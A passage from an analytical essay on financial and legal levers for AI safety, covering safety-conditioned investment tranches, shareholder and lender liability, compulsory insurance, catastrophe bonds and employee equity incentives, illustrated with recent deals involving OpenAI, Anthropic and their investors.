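L also depends on why the investor refuses. Other investors take a withdrawal over poor sales as a warning, but if the investor withdraws because a model failed a safety test, they may conclude that the business is fine and the first investor was too strict. They would worry more if the failure made lawsuits or a government ban likely. Publishing the test result would also alert customers and so raise L, which is why founders would resist it.

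Fixing the price of the second tranche in advance also weakens the safety condition. Suppose a startup agreed to sell an investor $50 million of new shares at a valuation of $200 million, not counting the new money, which would give the investor 20% of the company. If others later value the startup at $400 million, it could raise the same $50 million by giving up only about 11%, so losing the tranche would benefit the founders. The condition therefore puts strong pressure on a struggling startup but none on a very successful one, which is more likely to be building something powerful.

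Valuations in AI can move faster than this. Bloomberg's *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026) reported that Google was buying Anthropic shares in April 2026 at a valuation of $350 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026) reported that Amazon invested in Anthropic's next round before the end of June, at a valuation of $965 billion. A company whose valuation nearly triples in a few months can afford to lose one investor's instalment.

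### Paying for tests or for results

Investors can tie funding to a process, such as running agreed tests or reaching a security level, or to an outcome, such as a year without a serious accident. Outcomes are closer to what the public cares about, but they make poor conditions because a careless startup will usually go the year without a serious accident, and a careful one can still have bad luck.

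The formula needs one more term to show this. Let q be the chance that a startup fails even though it took every precaution. Complying then costs c + q × L, while skipping the precautions costs p × L, so the startup complies when

c ≤ (p − q) × L

The percentages below are invented, but the gap between the first row and the last would survive any realistic choice of figures.

| Condition for releasing the tranche | Chance a careless startup fails (p) | Chance a careful startup fails (q) | (p − q) × L, with L = $20m |
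| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It ran the agreed tests and reached the agreed security level | 50% | 5% | $9m |
| Its model scored below a danger threshold | 50% | 30% | $4m |
| It had no serious accident in the following year | 1% | 0.2% | $0.16m |

If precautions cost $5 million, the startup has enough reason to comply only under the condition in the top row. The accident condition would work only if losing the tranche cost the startup $625 million, more than six times the entire funding round. Investors could have that much leverage only over a very large company, which would have other ways to raise money.

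Accident conditions also give staff a reason to hide problems, because a startup that loses $50 million by reporting a near miss will report fewer of them. Investors can avoid this with a contract that lets them withhold the money if the startup conceals an accident but requires them to pay if it reports one promptly.

Process conditions have the opposite fault. The startup can meet them all without becoming safer, by running the agreed test half-heartedly or buying security equipment that its engineers switch off. The middle row of the table has a different problem, since a model may fail a danger test because it is very capable, not because anyone was careless. Developers who need a low score also have an incentive to train the model to the test. It makes more sense to require the startup to put named safeguards in place before release if the model scores above the threshold, and to have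 the evaluator check them before investors pay.

### What SoftBank's $20 billion paid for

Large AI investors have used conditional tranches, and at least one of these changed how a company was governed. In March 2025 the Japanese technology group SoftBank agreed to invest up to $40 billion in OpenAI and planned to bring in other investors for a quarter of that amount. SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025) scheduled a first payment of $10 billion for April and a second for December. The second payment would be up to $30 billion if OpenAI completed "a recapitalization of its economic waterfall" by the end of the year, or in some cases early 2026, and $10 billion if it did not.

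A company's economic waterfall is the set of rules for who gets paid, in what order and how much. OpenAI's included its profit caps, so $20 billion depended on OpenAI rebuilding a capital structure that it had adopted for the public's sake. OpenAI replaced the structure in October. On 26 December SoftBank paid $22.5 billion, and its *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025) puts the total with co-investors at $41 billion.

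OpenAI's managers also wanted the change, and investors had reportedly attached a similar demand to their money in 2024, so SoftBank's condition doesn't fully explain it. The condition also had two advantages that a safety condition will seldom have. Anyone could check it from legal documents, so p was close to 1, and very few investors could have replaced $20 billion at short notice. The deadline probably also strengthened Microsoft's bargaining position, because OpenAI needed its agreement to restructure.

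By contrast, SoftBank's next investment in OpenAI, a further $30 billion promised in February 2026, was subject only to "customary closing conditions", according to SoftBank's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026). The money was to come in three tranches on scheduled dates. SoftBank borrowed $10 billion on 1 July to pay for the second, as its *Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026) records, and scheduled the third for 1 October. An investor may stage payments only to give itself time to raise the money.

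### Paying for revenue and chips

Google has tied part of its funding for Anthropic to commercial performance. Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that Google would invest $10 billion immediately and another $30 billion if Anthropic hit performance targets. Anthropic's registration statement, filed in October, gives more detail but a smaller conditional amount. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) describes up to $20 billion that Anthropic could request until December 2030, subject to conditions in certain agreements for computing power and targets for revenue over the previous twelve months. Anthropic had not drawn any of it by the end of June.

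Amazon promised Anthropic up to $15 billion more, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reached milestones for computing capacity under the two companies' commercial agreements. The chipmaker AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic stock as it met milestones for delivering and deploying AMD's chips. These conditions suit investors who are also suppliers, because Anthropic receives more of their money as it uses more of their products.

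Revenue targets can make safety more expensive. Suppose the $5 million of precautions would also delay a product, creating a 30% chance of missing a revenue target, and that missing it would cost the startup $10 million. The expected cost of the precautions is then $8 million. At a 60% chance it is $11 million, which is more than the $10 million expected penalty in the first row of the compliance table. A startup that would otherwise have met the safety condition then ignores it because of another investor's revenue target.

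Anthropic probably feels little of this pressure at present. It told investors that it had historically exceeded Google's revenue targets, and the stock sale in November weakened the conditions further. According to Zinner, Google's and AMD's purchases turned $12.5 billion of conditional financing into cash, leaving $10 billion available from Google and $2.5 billion from AMD. But Anthropic's bills create the same pressure as revenue targets, and they are much larger. It has promised to pay Microsoft, Google and Amazon a total of at least $269 billion over the next decade, whether or not it uses the computing capacity.

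Outsiders can't check most of these conditions. Rijo notes that Anthropic blacked out Google's revenue targets and Amazon's capacity figures in the published contracts, as American securities rules allow for confidential details that are not material to investors. Amazon's investment in OpenAI also has undisclosed conditions. Amazon announced that it would invest $15 billion immediately and another $35 billion "when certain conditions are met". While the companies were still negotiating, Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) relayed a report that the $35 billion might depend on a stock market listing or on reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI). GeekWire, a technology news site, found that Amazon's filing redacted the milestone, and it treats the link to AGI as speculation. If the report was right, Amazon offered OpenAI the $35 billion partly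 for reaching the level of capability that worries safety researchers most.

None of the conditions these companies have disclosed rewards a safety result. Others may exist in side letters, the separate agreements in which private investors often put special terms and which they don't have to publish. But a secret condition does little to reassure the public, and other investors can't copy it.

Terms that can be copied matter because startups rely heavily on standard forms. Weiss cites a finding that 85% of the startup charters filed in 2022 followed the model published by the National Venture Capital Association, an American trade group. The association's model share purchase agreement already has optional wording for a second payment when a startup reaches a milestone. A tested safety milestone, with rules for evaluators and repairs, would fit in the same place and save each startup the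 expense of drafting its own.

### Who decides that a milestone has arrived?

Microsoft and OpenAI tried for years to make large sums depend on a technical judgement. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology originally stopped at AGI, and OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached that point, even though it had a large financial interest in the decision. Fortune (2025) reports that people saw this power as possible leverage over Microsoft, which reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early.

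The companies also struggled to define the milestone. OpenAI's public definition was a system that does most economically valuable thinking tasks at least as well as people. Willison (2026), a history of the clause by a software developer, includes a reported test of $100 billion in profits. Profit is far easier to verify than a comparison with human thinking, but it doesn't measure what a system can do.

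In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI, much as an outside evaluator would verify the conditions of a safety tranche. In February 2026 they said that the definition and the process had not changed. Two months later they removed most of the terms that depended on such a declaration. Under the agreement OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, OpenAI will share revenue with Microsoft until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. Willison interprets this as the end of the AGI clause.

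Two well-advised companies thus chose fixed dates and a cap over expert judgment, even after they had agreed on the experts. That is discouraging for funding tied to safety conditions, but AGI is an unusually vague milestone, and an enormous sum depended on it. Whether a company has run a particular test is a much narrower question. The episode is therefore stronger evidence against conditions such as "the model is safe" than against using outside evaluators.

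### DeepMind's condition had no second payment

Google bought the London AI laboratory DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. As a term of the sale, DeepMind's founders required Google to set up an ethics board, for the public's benefit, to oversee the technology. Google never published the board's membership. DeepMind's leaders later spent years negotiating for more legal independence, but had not won it when the talks ended in 2021.

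The founders had the most leverage just before they signed, when Google wanted the team and other buyers were interested. After the sale closed, they could withhold only their own work. They might have done better to keep some leverage, such as a right to recover certain technology if the board stopped meeting or if Google ignored the board's findings.

An investor who funds a startup in stages starts with plenty of influence but has none left after paying the last tranche. A right to demand the money back doesn't help much, because the startup has usually spent it by then. The investor can keep its influence for longer by making the last tranche large, but that leaves the startup with less money early on, when it most needs it.

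### The companies that can refuse

Staged funding will include safety conditions only if an investor wants them. An investor who cares only about returns would ask only for precautions that protect the company's value. Some investors do care about AI risk. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long funded research on the subject, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Anthropic's stock sale in November 2026 raised more than 900 times as much as that round. An investor who cares about safety can be influential at first but irrelevant a few years later, unless the early contracts oblige later investors to keep the safety conditions.

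Even early investors in the most sought-after AI companies have trouble imposing terms. *When Everyone Wants In*, a guide by the American law firm Goodwin, describes founders who demand control of the board and their own vetoes over future financing. These founders also narrow the vetoes investors normally get, so that an investor might be able to block a sale of the company only if it would return less than an agreed multiple of the investor's money. Private funds had $4.63 trillion waiting to be invested in mid-2025. Investors who believe that a few AI companies will win everything don't want to lose their place in a deal over a contract term.

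Some of these founders also negotiate two rounds at once, with the second at a higher price fixed in advance. This structure is very close to a safety tranche. It assures founders of their next funding, and a safety-minded investor could offer that assurance in exchange for a safety test. The fixed price would have to be high enough because, as noted earlier, founders will be happy to let the deal lapse if the company's value rises past it.

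Goodwin stresses that this is happening in a small part of the market, and that terms favourable to investors are still normal elsewhere. So the companies that can afford an alignment steward are mostly the ones that can refuse a safety tranche, while an ordinary startup may have to accept one. The tranche is therefore a useful addition to stewardship, because a small company building a protein-design tool might be dangerous long before anyone offered it a trust. It is much less useful with the largest developers. Goodwin also expects that terms from famous deals may spread to ordinary ones, which would reduce investors' leverage there too.

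Investors could recover some of it by acting together. If every likely backer required the same certificate, a startup that failed to get one could not turn to another investor, and L would rise towards the full value of the tranche. But an agreement among competing investors to refuse funding could raise antitrust problems, and one large fund that stayed out would be enough to make it ineffective.

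### Computing power as the instalment

Computing power is harder to replace than money, because only a few companies can supply it at the scale a leading AI developer needs. A supplier could require a security inspection before providing each new block of capacity. It could also cut off existing capacity if the customer later broke the rules, so it would still have leverage after the point where an investor had made the last payment.

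Existing contracts show how much the wording matters. Anthropic's agreement with SpaceXAI, a rival developer, would cost about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity. After an initial period ending in early 2027, either company can cancel on 90 days' notice, Zinner reports. A supplier with that right could press its customer hard on safety, or on anything else. If the supplier is also a competitor, it might claim a safety problem whenever its customer was about to overtake it.

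Governments can attach conditions to money or computing power without that conflict. A public agency doesn't profit from an early launch, and it can withhold a grant without reducing the value of shares it owns. Suppose it offers a startup $50 million worth of computing time at half price. A startup that loses the offer must pay $25 million more elsewhere, so L is $25 million. With p at one half, the expected penalty is $12.5 million, which exceeds the $5 million cost of the precautions. A 20% discount would be just enough. The agency could also grant the time month by month, and since it runs the machines, it could see when a large training run was under way.

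Public funders waive conditions too. Under the CHIPS Act of 2022, the US Commerce Department agreed to pay subsidies to chipmakers as they reached project milestones. When the Trump administration took its stake in Intel in August 2025, the two sides amended Intel's agreement to remove the milestones. Intel received about $5.7 billion sooner than planned, and the government gave up its power to withhold payment. An agency under pressure to help a national AI champion could waive a safety test in the same way.

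The scale of the industry limits how much influence public funding can have. A $25 million subsidy matters a great deal to a startup with $50 million in the bank, but very little to Anthropic after its stock sale. Public computing power could bring small developers and researchers leaving universities to start companies under safety conditions while they have few alternatives. A developer that can pay full price for its own data centres can decline the offer and avoid the safety test that comes with it.

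## Can owners and lenders be made to bear more of the cost of a disaster?

Liability law applies even to a developer rich enough to refuse a funder's safety conditions. Courts can already order a company to compensate the people it injures, but its owners seldom have to pay the full amount. Under limited liability, the normal rule for corporations, shareholders can lose the money they put in but nothing else they own. If a company worth $1 billion causes $10 billion of harm, its shareholders lose $1 billion and most of the harm goes uncompensated.

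Lawyers call someone who cannot pay the full damages "judgment-proof". *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that such people take part in dangerous activities too often and take too little care, because someone with $30,000 treats a possible liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000. Let x be the cost of care, p(x) the chance of an accident, which falls as x rises, and H the harm. The best level of care for society minimizes x + p(x) × H. An injurer who is indifferent to risk and has assets of A, less than H, minimizes x + p(x) × A and therefore spends less on care.

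### How much would owners need to lose?

Suppose a company can release a model that will earn 10 with 99% probability and cause harm of 5,000 with 1% probability. Its owners can lose at most 100. Their expected gain is 9.9 − 1 = 8.9, so they release it, although the expected value to society is 9.9 − 50 = −40.1. Doubling the owners' maximum loss to 200 would only reduce their expected gain to 7.9. They would hold the model back only if they stood to lose more than 990.

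It takes less to make them careful. Suppose safeguards costing 3 would cut the chance of disaster to 0.1%. The release would then be worth about 2 to society.

| What owners stand to lose | Their expected gain without safeguards | Their expected gain with safeguards | What they do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 8.9 | 6.9 | Release without safeguards |
| 200 | 7.9 | 6.8 | Release without safeguards |
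| 400 | 5.9 | 6.6 | Release with safeguards |
| 990 | 0 | 6.0 | Release with safeguards |

The owners start paying for safeguards at an exposure of about 323. These figures assume strict liability, under which a company pays for any harm it causes. Under negligence, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. If a court counts the safeguards as reasonable care, owners who buy them owe nothing, so an exposure of about 291 is enough to make them buy. Shavell shows that negligence generally gives people with few assets a stronger reason to be careful than strict liability does. But a careful company pays nothing for the harm it still causes, so it may go ahead with a release that is too dangerous even with every reasonable precaution.

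A profit cap reduces the owners' gain but not their loss. With gains capped at 5, they still expect 3.95 from the unsafe release, so they go ahead. The cap would have to fall to about 1 to stop them. A cap of 5 does make them willing to buy the safeguards, as Romeo's cap did in the earlier Alpha example, and this raises their expected gain to 4.9. But a cap is a poor way to stop a release that no precaution would make acceptable. If no safeguards existed, combining the cap of 5 with greater liability would halve the exposure needed to stop the release, from 990 to 495.

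### Sending shareholders the bill

In 1991 the law professors Hansmann and Kraakman proposed in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* that shareholders pay any damages their company could not. They would apply this only to torts (wrongs such as injuries to outsiders), because lenders can charge a risky company more interest, but an injured stranger never had a chance to bargain.

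Under proportional liability, each shareholder would pay for damage the company can't cover, in proportion to their stake. Suppose an investor owns 5% of a hotel company whose other owners have no money, and a fire causes $200 million more damage than the company can pay. The investor would owe $10 million. Under joint and several liability, victims could collect the full $200 million from that one investor. Proportional liability leaves some victims unpaid, but a share costs a rich buyer no more to hold than it costs a poor buyer, so shares can still trade normally.

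Shareholders would try to sell their shares before they had to pay. Hansmann and Kraakman would therefore hold liable whoever owned the shares when victims filed their claims or when managers first learned that claims were very likely, whichever came first. They expected shareholders to be able to bear the losses. An investor with 5% of a $100,000 portfolio in a company that caused unpaid damages of five times its value would lose $25,000.

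That calculation works for a large listed company but not for a startup, which can cause harm far greater than its value. Suppose someone pays $100,000 for 1% of a young AI company, which then causes $1 billion of harm it cannot pay for. The investor owes $10 million, a hundred times the investment. Few people would fund startups on those terms.

Large AI companies have owners who could pay. If Anthropic had $100 billion of unpaid damages, Amazon would owe about $14.6 billion and Google about $13.4 billion, based on their holdings after the stock offering. An investor who pressed a steward to release a product early would then risk its own money if the product was unsafe. Large investors could reduce that risk by replacing shares with loans or supply contracts, although Hansmann and Kraakman think courts could treat a loan as a share if it was obviously a share in disguise.

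Companies might also move dangerous work to owners with little to lose, whom Hansmann and Kraakman call "high rollers". When oil companies faced heavy liability for spills in 1990, one trader offered to own their cargoes at sea for 20 cents a barrel and move to Switzerland, out of reach of American courts. Hansmann and Kraakman think such people are rare, because they must be competent, willing to risk bankruptcy, and rich enough to finance a business but too poor to pay for a disaster. They are rarest in industries that need specialized assets, which lenders cannot easily resell. AI looks more like oil shipping in this respect, since a small company can rent its computing power. One remedy suggested for tankers was to make the companies that produce or receive the oil liable as well, and a legislature could likewise extend liability to an AI developer's main customers or computing suppliers.

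LoPucki's *Against Limited Liability* objects that proportional liability could require thousands of lawsuits. It proposes instead to hold liable whoever controlled the company at the time of the wrongful act, even someone who owned no shares. This rule would fit AI companies whose founders keep control while selling most of the stock. But because the test is whether someone actually exercised control, an alignment steward such as a trust might become liable by overruling the founders and could avoid liability by staying passive. The law would need to exempt stewards, or they would have a reason never to use their powers.

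### What double liability did to American banks

The United States tried a milder version of shareholder liability on its banks, known as double liability. From the 1860s, shareholders in a failed national bank could lose their investment and also owe up to the face value of their shares. Most states had similar rules for the banks they chartered. From 1913, shareholders in national banks who sold within 60 days before a failure still had to pay if the buyer could not. Congress began to abolish double liability in 1933, when it introduced federal deposit insurance.

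Jonathan Macey and Geoffrey Miller, in *Double Liability of Bank Shareholders* (1992), found that receivers of national banks recovered about half of what they demanded from shareholders. Even so, the threat of liability seems to have made banks more cautious. Richard Grossman compared states with different rules in *Double Liability and Bank Risk Taking* (2001) and found that banks under double liability took less risk, except in periods of widespread financial distress.

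Later work found that extra shareholder liability helped even in the worst of those periods, the Great Depression. In *Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure* (2021), Felipe Aldunate and colleagues compared about 4,200 state banks of similar size in neighbouring states. Banks with ordinary limited liability got into distress 29% more often than banks whose shareholders faced extra liability. Comparing neighbouring states removes many differences in local economies, but states chose their own rules and may have differed in other ways.

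These results are good evidence that owners respond to a larger possible loss, but weaker evidence of how they would respond to a possible catastrophe. A failed bank's losses are usually smaller than its total assets, so a second payment from shareholders can cover much of the gap. In the AI example, the harm is fifty times what the owners have at stake, so doubling what they could lose changes little. Ordinary investors in a startup could accept double liability, since the person who paid $100,000 would owe at most another $100,000, but it is too weak to stop a catastrophic gamble.

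### Insurance that depends on inspection

Insurance can make owners pay for a disaster in advance, through premiums. But owners who cannot pay for the full harm have little reason to buy enough insurance voluntarily, which is the argument for making it compulsory. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 in assets who insures against a $100,000 liability spends seven-tenths of the premium on damages they would never have had to pay.

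Suppose the law requires the owners in the AI example to buy 400 of insurance cover on top of their own 100. A premium that matches the risk is 4 without safeguards and 0.4 with them. The owners' expected gain is then 4.9 without safeguards and 6.5 with them, so they buy the safeguards. But if the insurer cannot tell whether the safeguards are in place, it charges the same premium either way and the owners go without them. If the insurance also covered the owners' own 100, they would lose what little reason they still had to be careful.

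The effect of insurance therefore depends on what the insurer can observe. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) gives the example of American Nuclear Insurers, which employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and bases its premiums partly on the results. AI is harder to assess because it changes quickly and most of the experts work for the developers. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, acknowledges this difficulty but argues that even crude premiums based on a developer's size would discourage some risky activity.

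Trout recommends requiring only a few leading developers to insure against named catastrophes, each for at least about $2 billion. The policies would have to cover biological weapons and failures of critical infrastructure, which ordinary policies usually exclude. Developers could not use captives, the in-house insurers that large companies own, because a captive has no reason to challenge its parent. Trout expects that requiring many developers to carry about $100 million of cover would achieve little, since insurers would spread their attention over many small policies.

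Insurers told Trout they might charge 6% to 10% of the coverage limit per year for a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover. At that rate, $300 million of cover would cost $18 million to $30 million a year, more than most startups could afford. Requiring cover only from the largest developers avoids that problem but leaves out a small company with a dangerous specialized model. Trout doubts that ordinary insurers would sell more than $500 million of cover. Beyond that amount, the developers would have to form a mutual, an insurer they own together, or the government would have to make insurers pool the risk.

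Trout also thought it plausible in 2025 that a $20 billion liability, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover, would bankrupt most AI startups. Anthropic has since raised about six times that much in its stock offering and private sale. A $2 billion policy would add little to what victims could collect from Anthropic, so for the richest developers the main benefit of insurance would come from inspections.

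An insurer can also stop an activity by refusing to cover it. Nearly all major oil ports require tankers to carry liability insurance. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how Iran's oil exports collapsed when ships carrying its oil could not get that cover. Under a compulsory scheme for AI, an insurer's refusal could block a release even when every owner and lender wanted it. Insurers would then have a veto like that of a golden share, but they would use it to protect their own money and might ignore harms that nobody could sue over.

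Instead of requiring insurance, a government could require developers to deposit money before a release. Shavell (2005) warns in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* that asset requirements can exclude parties who should be allowed to operate. In the AI example, if tying up money costs 2% a year, a deposit of 990 costs 19.8, nearly three times what the release earns after paying for safeguards. The deposit would therefore stop the safe release as well as the unsafe one. Regulators could set a smaller requirement as a condition of a licence, but it would also do less to deter unsafe releases.

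### Charging for near misses

Some disasters would be so large that no court could collect the damages. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes making developers pay for that risk earlier, through punitive damages when they cause a smaller accident of a related kind.

Suppose a developer has assets worth 1,000 and its carelessness creates a 1% chance of harm worth 5,000. It could pay for only a fifth of it, so the expected unpaid damage is 1% of 4,000, or 40. The carelessness also creates a 10% chance of a small accident that causes harm worth 20. If a court adds 400 in punitive damages after the small accident, the developer expects to pay an extra 40, which makes up for the missing deterrence.

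The method stops working if near misses are rare. If the chance of a small accident is only 2%, punitive damages would have to be 2,000, which is more than the developer has. Weil concedes this and adds that the damages should depend on how closely the small harm is linked to the large risk. Bad medical advice from a chatbot may reveal very little about whether the same model could help someone make a biological weapon. The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* outlines Weil's wider plan, which also includes strict liability and insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. Insurance would help when developers can't afford punitive damages, provided their policies cover such damages.

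American courts might refuse to award such sums. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation would rarely be constitutional, and 400 is twenty times the harm in this example. Scholars also disagree about whether larger awards would help. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) note in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that limiting or banning punitive damages, which conflicts with Weil's proposal, would make AI risks easier to insure.

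### Debt that changes after an accident

Lenders usually lose less than shareholders when a company fails, and paying them in bankruptcy can leave less for victims. Secured lenders, who have a claim on particular assets, are paid from those assets first, and victims share what remains with the other creditors. If a company has assets of 100 and owes 60 to secured lenders, its victims can collect at most 40. Paying victims first would give lenders a reason to investigate safety and charge careless developers more. Hansmann and Kraakman would instead pay lenders first, but only because their plan lets victims collect the rest of their damages from shareholders.

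A loan contract can also make lenders share the cost. Banks issue contingent convertible bonds, or CoCos, which turn into shares or lose their value if the bank's capital falls below a set level. An AI company could issue similar bonds that convert or lose their value after a defined safety event, such as a serious accident or the theft of a model.

The terms matter. Suppose a company has assets of 1,000 and debts of 300, so its shareholders own 700. An accident then costs it 200.

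| What happens to the debt | Lenders end with | Original shareholders end with |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 300 | 500 |
| It loses all its value | 0 | 800 |
| It becomes 30% of the shares | 240 | 560 |
| It becomes 60% of the shares | 480 | 320 |

If the debt loses all its value, shareholders end up 100 richer than before the accident. If the debt converts into 60% of the shares, shareholders lose heavily, but lenders gain 180 and so have a reason to hope for an accident. Either way, the two groups share the same 800, so the contract only changes how they split the loss. Investors lose more in total only if money goes to victims.

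The evidence on bank CoCos is mixed. *CoCo Issuance and Bank Fragility* (Stefan Avdjiev and colleagues, 2020) found that the price of insuring against a bank's default fell after it issued CoCos, especially if they were the kind that convert into shares. Investors evidently thought the bank's other lenders were safer, but that doesn't show that managers became more careful. A 2021 Bank of England working paper by Mahmoud Fatouh and colleagues found that banks took more risk after issuing CoCos, particularly when the terms would shift wealth from bondholders to shareholders, which is the danger described in the second row of the table.

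When UBS rescued Credit Suisse in March 2023, the Swiss regulator cancelled about 16 billion francs of Credit Suisse's CoCos, while its shareholders received about 3 billion francs. Credit Suisse's reported capital had not fallen far enough to trigger the bonds automatically. The regulator relied on other terms and emergency powers, and in October 2025 a Swiss court ruled that it had lacked a sufficient legal basis. If a trigger based on audited accounts can lead to years of litigation, one based on a "serious AI accident" would need a very precise definition.

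Catastrophe bonds avoid the gift to shareholders. Investors put money in a trust and earn high interest, but if a defined disaster happens, some or all of their money is used to pay claims. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes these bonds for leading AI developers, to cover risks that insurers cannot. *AI Risk Bonds* (Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini, 2026) proposes similar bonds for present-day AI, with interest rates that rise with a system's risk so that careless developers pay more for capital. A bond of 400 would have the same effect as the insurance in the earlier example if investors could see whether the safeguards were in place.

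Investors may find that harder than an insurer would. Trout and colleagues point out that developers know far more than investors about the danger, so someone would still have to do the costly work of assessing it. These bonds make up only about 0.5% of cyber cover. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) says that nobody has a suitable measure of AI losses to use as a trigger, and that a bond with a poor trigger might not pay when real losses occur. For instance, a bond that paid out after a certain number of deaths would pay nothing if an AI system emptied thousands of bank accounts.

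### Proving who caused the harm

Letting victims collect more from owners helps only if the victims can win in court. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill from a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, would impose strict liability on leading developers for catastrophic harm. The institute argues that victims cannot prove carelessness when the developer holds the evidence about its training and safety choices.

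Under strict liability, victims don't have to prove that the developer was careless, but they normally still have to prove that the model contributed to their injuries. If a terrorist used two chatbots, a textbook and a chemistry degree to make a weapon, it may be impossible to tell whether either chatbot made a difference. A legislature could require developers to keep records of dangerous requests, or have courts presume that a model contributed unless its developer showed otherwise. That presumption would make some developers pay for harm they did not cause.

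Other proposals would reduce developers' liability. Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) would protect certified developers from tort claims over users' misuse, in return for meeting private safety standards. This could improve routine precautions, but a certified developer's owners would lose much of their remaining financial reason to worry about misuse. Ramakrishnan takes a middle position, defending negligence as a liability standard with some qualifications. Courts often judge negligence by industry practice, and Trout warns that under that standard an insurer covering every developer might prefer to keep industry standards low.

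### When the harm exceeds everyone's money

US property and casualty insurers together have a financial cushion of about $1.1 trillion, by Trout's figures, and they need it for every other risk they cover. A large enough AI disaster would exhaust any private fund. The Price-Anderson Act addresses this problem for the nuclear industry by dividing the cost of an accident into layers. Trout and colleagues describe insurers covering roughly the first $500 million, nuclear operators together covering about $13 billion more, and the government acting as a backstop.

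*Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* (Friedman, 2025) proposes using the second layer for AI, with other leading developers paying what a bankrupt one could not. In the AI example, the careless company would still lose only 100, and its rivals would owe 4,900. The careless company's owners would therefore still expect 8.9 from the release. The plan improves safety only if the rivals can inspect and restrain the company, for example through the rules of a shared mutual. They would have a strong reason to do so, but also a commercial reason to exaggerate the danger of a competitor's product.

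A government could instead charge for the risk before the release. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes a compulsory public scheme whose fees depend on each developer's risk. In the example, a fee equal to the expected unpaid harm would be 49 without safeguards and 4.9 with them. The owners would then lose 40.1 on average without safeguards and gain about 2 with them. These amounts equal society's expected loss and gain, so the owners would release the model with safeguards. They could not escape the fee through bankruptcy, because the government would collect it in advance.

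The fee is only as accurate as the risk estimate it is based on. Trout would survey experts, including the developers, using a scoring method designed to reward honest answers, but there is no record of past catastrophes to check their estimates against. If the experts put the chance of disaster without safeguards at 0.1% instead of 1%, the fee would fall to 4.9, and the owners would again expect a profit from the unsafe release.

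An investor who threatens to close the company may sway a steward, but not a tax collector or a court. A national law would also bind every developer it can reach, which excludes foreign companies with no assets in the country. But even a well-enforced law would not cover the harm a developer does by provoking a race. Weil argues, in a post for the Institute for Law & AI, that liability cannot properly charge a developer for this. If one company's release leads its rivals to cut their own safety testing, and one of them then causes a disaster, the first company owes the victims nothing.

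## Can pay and votes turn employees and executives into a check on risk?

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, argues that owning part of an AI company makes employees push for profit. Most of the employees who train and test AI models own part of their company. Their ownership would weaken what ought to be a strong check on risk, because these employees are often the first to see that a model is dangerous and are hard to replace. The chapter uses the term "superstakeholders" for employees and suppliers who are essential to a company and also hold large stakes in its future profits. OpenAI and Anthropic shielded their boards from shareholders, but they also gave such stakes to people who could cripple the company by leaving, and those people now have the same profit motive as shareholders.

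The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined the term "amoral drift" for the way listed companies abandon their social commitments. A small shareholder may dislike a takeover bidder's plan to raise profits by polluting but sell anyway, because one sale won't decide the outcome. Managers who fear such a bid start polluting first. According to the chapter, the drift in a private AI company can begin with staff and suppliers instead.

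An employee who earns only a salary has reason to be cautious, since they may lose their job if the company's gamble fails and earn nothing extra if it succeeds. But startups make up for low salaries with shares, which give employees part of the gains. AI researchers also have less to fear from a failure than most people, because other companies are eager to hire them.

### What options and share sales do

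An option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price, usually the share's value when the company granted the option. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff held about 1.8 billion options at an average price of $2.91, plus other awards equivalent to 1.1 billion shares. At the offer price of $83, each option was worth about $80. *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (Fore, 2026) puts the total value of staff holdings at $232 billion, or about $44 million for each of 5,300 employees. Early employees pull that average up, but by one estimate as many as 2,800 people hold more than $10 million each. A 10% fall in the share price would cost someone with the average holding about $4.5 million.

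An option granted at $2.91 now behaves much like a share, but one granted at $83 doesn't, because its holder gains if the share price rises and loses nothing if it falls. Suppose a hasty release is equally likely to move the price to $113 or $33, while waiting leaves it at $83.

| | Value of a share | Value of an early employee's option ($2.91) | Value of a new employee's option ($83) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
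| Company waits | $83 | $80 | $0 |
| Release goes well | $113 | $110 | $30 |
| Release goes badly | $33 | $30 | $0 |
| Average if it releases | $73 | $70 | $15 |

Shareholders and early employees lose $10 on average from the release, but the new employee gains $15. A company that pays new staff in ordinary shares avoids this problem, though those staff still profit from any risk that mostly falls on outsiders.

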